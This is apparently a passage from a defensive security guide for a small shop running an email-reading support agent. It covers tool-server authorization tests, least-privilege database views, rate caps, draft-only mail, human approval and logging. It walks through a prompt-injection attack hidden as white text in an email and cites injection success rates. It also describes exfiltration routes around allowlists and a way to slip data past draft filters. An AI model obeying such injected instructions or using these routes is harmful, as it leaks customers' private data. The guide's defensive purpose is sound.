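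The customer database can't tell users apart, so the tool server has to enforce each user's permissions itself. If the support lead's token allows only lookups, the server should return a 403 error when the assistant tries to change a record. The server can name the missing permission in its reply so that the assistant can ask the support lead to approve it.

### Checklist for the shop's tool server

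The agent program has no user to log in, so it needs its own credentials for the authorization server, such as a workload certificate. Before staff connect their assistants, the shop should run these tests through the tool server's public address, using test accounts and an invented customer.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Request the tool list, then call the lookup function, without a token | Error 401 both times |
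| Call the lookup function with an expired token | Error 401 |
| Call it with a valid token for another of the shop's services | Error 401 |
| Try to change the invented customer's record with a lookup-only token | Error 403, and the record stays the same |
| Register an unknown program | Refusal |
| Change the redirect address in a login link | An error page, with no redirect to the new address |
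| Start a login without a PKCE challenge, then with the `plain` method | Refusal both times |
| Redeem the same authorization code twice | The second attempt fails |
| Open the consent page | It shows the program's name, permissions and redirect address |
| Search the mailboxes of two test users | Each search returns only that user's email |

If only the third test fails, the tool server probably checks that a token is genuine but not which service it is for. If the shop keeps its static key for now, it can skip the OAuth tests and check that the tool server rejects missing, empty and wrong keys.

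## Limiting the damage a reachable agent can do

The shop now controls who can connect to its agent, but emails from strangers still reach the model. The shop should assume that a stranger will sometimes direct the agent through an email, and limit what the agent can do when that happens.

### How an email redirects the agent

Suppose an attacker wants the shop's customer list and can't reach any of its ports.

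1. The attacker emails the support address with an ordinary question about a late parcel. Below the question, in white text on a white background, are instructions for the agent to look up other customers and put their details in its reply.
2. The agent program fetches the email through the tool server and adds it to the text for the model, which already contains the shop's own instructions and the list of tools.
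3. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text and can't reliably tell which parts came from the shop.
4. If the attack works, the model picks the lookup function with the inputs that the attacker wanted. The tool server runs it with its stored database password.
5. The model drafts an answer about the parcel, includes the customer details, and picks the function that sends mail.

The attack causes no failed login, just as when a stranger calls the tool server directly. The attacker also doesn't need to know much about the shop. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and affect every agent that summarizes it.

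If an agent with long-term memory saves the attacker's instructions as a note, they can influence its conversations long after someone deletes the email, according to the survey of OpenClaw security by Wang and colleagues. The shop can avoid this by starting each customer's case with an empty memory, though the agent will then forget useful details from earlier cases.

### The dangerous combination

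The software developer Simon Willison helped coin the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines three abilities. The shop's agent has them all:

- access to private data (the customer database)
- exposure to untrusted content (emails from strangers)
- a way to send data out (the function that sends email)

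Removing an agent's exposure to untrusted content, its access to private data, or its ability to send data out prevents this kind of theft. This is harder than it sounds because one tool can provide all three. GitHub's official tool server could read public comments that anyone can write, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. Even a tool that only loads images can send data out, since the model can put stolen text in an image's web address and the attacker's server will log the request.

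Willison's argument covers data theft but not sabotage. If an email causes the agent to change a delivery address, the shop loses a parcel even though no data has leaked, so the agent also needs limits on what it can change.

### How often attacks succeed

Recent models resist injection much better than those of a year ago. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from a test in which the security company Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

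| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. For comparison, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates from November 2025 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. (If each attempt had been independent, a hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time, so a model that resists an attacker's first few tries does tend to resist later ones.)

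The comparison overstates the progress if newer models are tested against old attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts in July. The rate rose to 4.8% in September, when the tests included 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios. Some requests also went to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

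Gray Swan also tested an automated attacker that adapts to its target, training it on 40 coding scenarios and giving it 200 attempts at each. Without a filter, 57% of the attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. A filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming text cut this to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filter.

Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than real life, because real attackers don't know the exact setup and they risk detection with each attempt. This is only partly true of the shop, because its support address is public and an attacker could practise on a private copy of the same agent software.

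In that test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers when a safety filter diverts a request. An owner should therefore find out which other models a product can switch to.

It works better to combine two filters, one that checks incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions before they run. In a browser test, none of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded with both filters on, compared with 29 without them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar result from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks on three Claude models succeeded. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own reviewing system and 19.03% without it.

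Both tests reused attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they are weaker evidence of how the current model handles attacks designed for it. Anthropic sells the models and paid for the outside test. Willison would like more independent confirmation.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports a less favorable result. It tests agents on realistic office tasks and is probably closer to the shop's situation. With five attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The last two are too close to rank. The original 21 models averaged 34.9%, and the worst was 91.4%.

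Choosing a resistant model is therefore one of the easiest improvements to make. It isn't enough on its own, because attackers can try a public mailbox as many times as they like. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### A narrower database account

OpenClaw's users mostly recommend limits enforced outside the model. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 suggestions from Reddit comments, and the recurring ones include granting fewer permissions, isolating the agent, restricting its network access and requiring human approval. The study didn't test whether these measures work, but the reasoning is sound, because a database that blocks a query will block it even if a malicious email has persuaded the agent to send it.

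The shop's tool server currently logs in with an account that can read and change every customer record. To answer questions about orders, it needs only a few columns, and usually only recent customers. In PostgreSQL, a common database program, an administrator could set this up as follows:

```
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;   -- set its password separately

CREATE VIEW agent_customers WITH (security_barrier) AS
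  SELECT customer_id, name, email, order_status
  FROM customers
  WHERE last_order > current_date - 90;

GRANT SELECT ON agent_customers TO agent_reader;
```

A view is a stored query that programs can read like a table. The new account can read this view but not the table behind it, so it can't see home addresses or customers who last ordered more than 90 days ago. The `security_barrier` setting prevents some tricks for revealing the hidden rows. To test the account, the administrator logs in as `agent_reader` and tries to read the `customers` table and to change a record through the view. The database should refuse both. The administrator also has to delete the old password from the tool server, or an intruder there could use it instead.

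If 8,000 of the 50,000 customers ordered in the last 90 days, nobody can take more than 8,000 records through this account. The drawback is that staff have to answer questions about older orders themselves.

The agent also loses the ability to change records. It can still save requested changes in a separate table, using an account that can only add rows to that table, and an employee then applies them. A customer who moves house may wait a few hours for the new address to take effect, but the delay is reasonable because it prevents silent changes to 50,000 records.

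The shop can also tie each lookup to the email that prompted it. The agent program passes the sender's address to the tool server, and the model can't change that address. The tool server then returns only that customer's record. In the earlier attack, the model could still try to look up other customers, but the tool server would return the attacker's own order.

This is probably the most useful limit for a support agent. It depends on the mail provider detecting forged senders, and it doesn't help customers who write from an address other than the one they ordered with.

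### Caps on rows and calls

If the agent needs to search more widely, caps slow copying. The table shows how long an intruder would need to copy all 50,000 records through the original account, assuming one call per second where there is no daily cap.

| Rows per call | Calls per day | Time to copy everything |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No cap | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| 20 | No cap | 42 minutes |
| 100 | 200 | 2.5 days |
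| 20 | 200 | 12.5 days |

With both caps, anyone can copy at most 4,000 records a day (200 calls × 20 records), so copying 50,000 would take 12.5 days. The daily cap accounts for most of that delay. It doesn't protect the first 4,000 records, however, because an intruder can make 200 calls in 3 minutes 20 seconds. Adding a limit of 30 calls an hour would reduce the loss in the first hour to 600 records.

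The agent normally makes about 200 lookups a day, so with a cap of 200, some customers would have to wait for a person on busy days. An intruder who used the whole allowance would also stop the agent from answering anyone, which the shop would notice quickly. A cap of 300 would be more practical, but an intruder who used only the 100 spare lookups a day could copy everything in 25 days without disrupting the service, so the shop still has to check the logs.

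These times hold only if the caps are enforced outside the agent. An instruction to the model to look up no more than 20 customers fails if an injection overrides it, and it doesn't restrict a stranger who calls the tool server directly. A setting in the control panel is little better, since an attacker with the owner's token could turn it off, as happened to OpenClaw's approval prompts in CVE-2026-25253. The tool server or the database should keep the count for each credential, so that starting a new conversation doesn't reset the total.

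A row cap also fails if the tool accepts whatever SQL query the caller writes. SQL has functions that join many values into one, so a caller could pack all 50,000 customers into a single row. The tool server should instead offer a few fixed lookups, and staff can run unusual queries themselves.

### Drafting without sending

If the agent can only write drafts, an employee sees each reply before it leaves. The tool server shouldn't offer a function that sends mail, and its credential shouldn't allow sending either. Some mail providers combine drafting and sending in one permission, in which case the shop can block sending at the firewall. The rules in the zero-trust section let the tool server reach the provider on port 993 to read mail and port 587 to send it. Saving a draft normally uses port 993, so the shop can remove port 587. A thief who copied the credential could still send mail from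 another computer.

An agent's drafts need to be plain text. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let an agent email its own user without approval. The message stayed in the user's inbox, but it could contain images from outside websites, and opening it requested those images from addresses that could carry stolen data. An employee who opened a draft with such an image could leak data before deciding whether to send it.

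If the shop sends 150 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes 75 minutes. The shop could reduce this time by automating the simplest replies. For a question about a late parcel, the model would only choose a template, and an ordinary program would insert the order status and address the reply to the customer on the order. An attacker could trigger the wrong template but couldn't add text to it.

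An attacker could also send an email that instructs the agent to forward its owner's password resets to the attacker and then delete them, as in Willison's example. This is another reason to move the shop's important accounts to an email address that the agent can't read, which takes an hour or two and almost no work after that. Filtering the resets into another folder is a weaker fix, because the agent's credential often gives it access to every folder and the filter will miss some messages.

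### What outgoing-connection rules miss

Network segmentation already limits the shop's tool server to the database and the mail provider. This blocks the simplest thefts, in which the agent sends data to the attacker's website. The main drawback is that the agent can't check a courier's tracking page or open a link from a customer unless somebody allows the site.

Security researchers have shown several ways around such lists:

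- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect to Anthropic's own service, as it must. The injected instructions included the attacker's key for that service, so the agent could upload files to the attacker's account there.
- Google's Antigravity, a coding tool, allowed a website by default where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests.
- Salesforce's Agentforce read instructions that an outsider had entered in a company's contact form. Its list of trusted image sites still included a domain that had expired. The researchers registered the domain and received the company's sales contacts.

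In each case the rule allowed the connection because the destination was on the list. A permitted site is safe only if an attacker can't receive data there, and somebody has to remove old entries before their domains expire.

The shop has a harder problem, because the attacker can be one of its customers and the agent's job is to reply to the people who write to it. If a reply about a late parcel also contains 20 other customers' details, it still goes to the usual mail provider over a permitted connection. A firewall that checks only destinations won't block it, just as it won't block data stolen inside a tool server's normal reply.

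Willison argues that sending data out is generally the easiest of the three abilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI took that approach with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests but doesn't try to keep injected text away from the model. OpenAI's security chief acknowledges that the mode reduces what ChatGPT can do and recommends it for people at higher risk. For a support agent, restricting access to private data is usually easier, because the shop must reply to customers but can keep the agent from reading other people's records.

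A program can also check each draft for email addresses or phone numbers that belong to another customer. This would catch a careless attacker, but one who asked the model to spell the details backwards would probably get past it. An employee reading the draft might still notice the garbled text.

### Approving the few actions that matter

The shop's agent can't currently delete records or make payments. If the shop adds those functions, or lets the agent email many customers at once, a person should approve each use. But people stop reading approval requests when they get too many.

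Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The human testers refused only six that the filter would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

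The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own company's money. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask for approval less often. In ordinary use, people rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to a series of small steps.

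A sensible rule for the shop would require approval for every deletion, every payment, and any message to more than ten people. The tool server should count recipients over the whole day, because an agent could otherwise send 500 separate emails without approval. Somebody can properly read two or three requests a day, but if the rule produces 50, the shop should change it.

The approval request should show the exact amount, recipients or records. The tool server should take these from the function call, since the model's summary could be misleading. It should also refuse to run the function if anything changes after approval. Approval should happen outside the agent, behind a separate login, so that an intruder in the control panel can't approve their own requests. Requiring approval can delay actions; for example, a refund requested on Friday evening may have to wait until Monday.

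### Logging prompts and tool calls

To trace an attack, the shop needs to connect an action to the text that caused it. For each step, the log should record:

- the email or staff instruction that started the task
- the full text sent to the model, including the results of earlier tool calls
- the function the model chose and its inputs
- the number of rows returned, or the recipients of a message
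- who approved the action, if it needed approval

Suppose a customer complains that a stranger has their phone number. The shop searches the log for that customer's record and finds a lookup at 14:02. The log entry also shows which email prompted the lookup, and an employee finds the hidden text in that email. The shop can then search for other emails with the same text and see which customers they affected.

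The agent program should log the prompts, and the tool server should keep its own record of calls. A call that appears only in the tool server's record didn't come from the agent, so someone else may be using the server directly. Both programs should send their logs to another machine as they work, through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them.

These logs will contain customers' emails and parts of their records, which makes them another target for thieves. The shop could log customer numbers and row counts instead of full results, but then it would be harder to work out exactly what had leaked. Keeping the full text for 30 days and the shorter version for a year is a reasonable compromise, as long as somebody checks the logs often enough to notice an attack before the full text is deleted.
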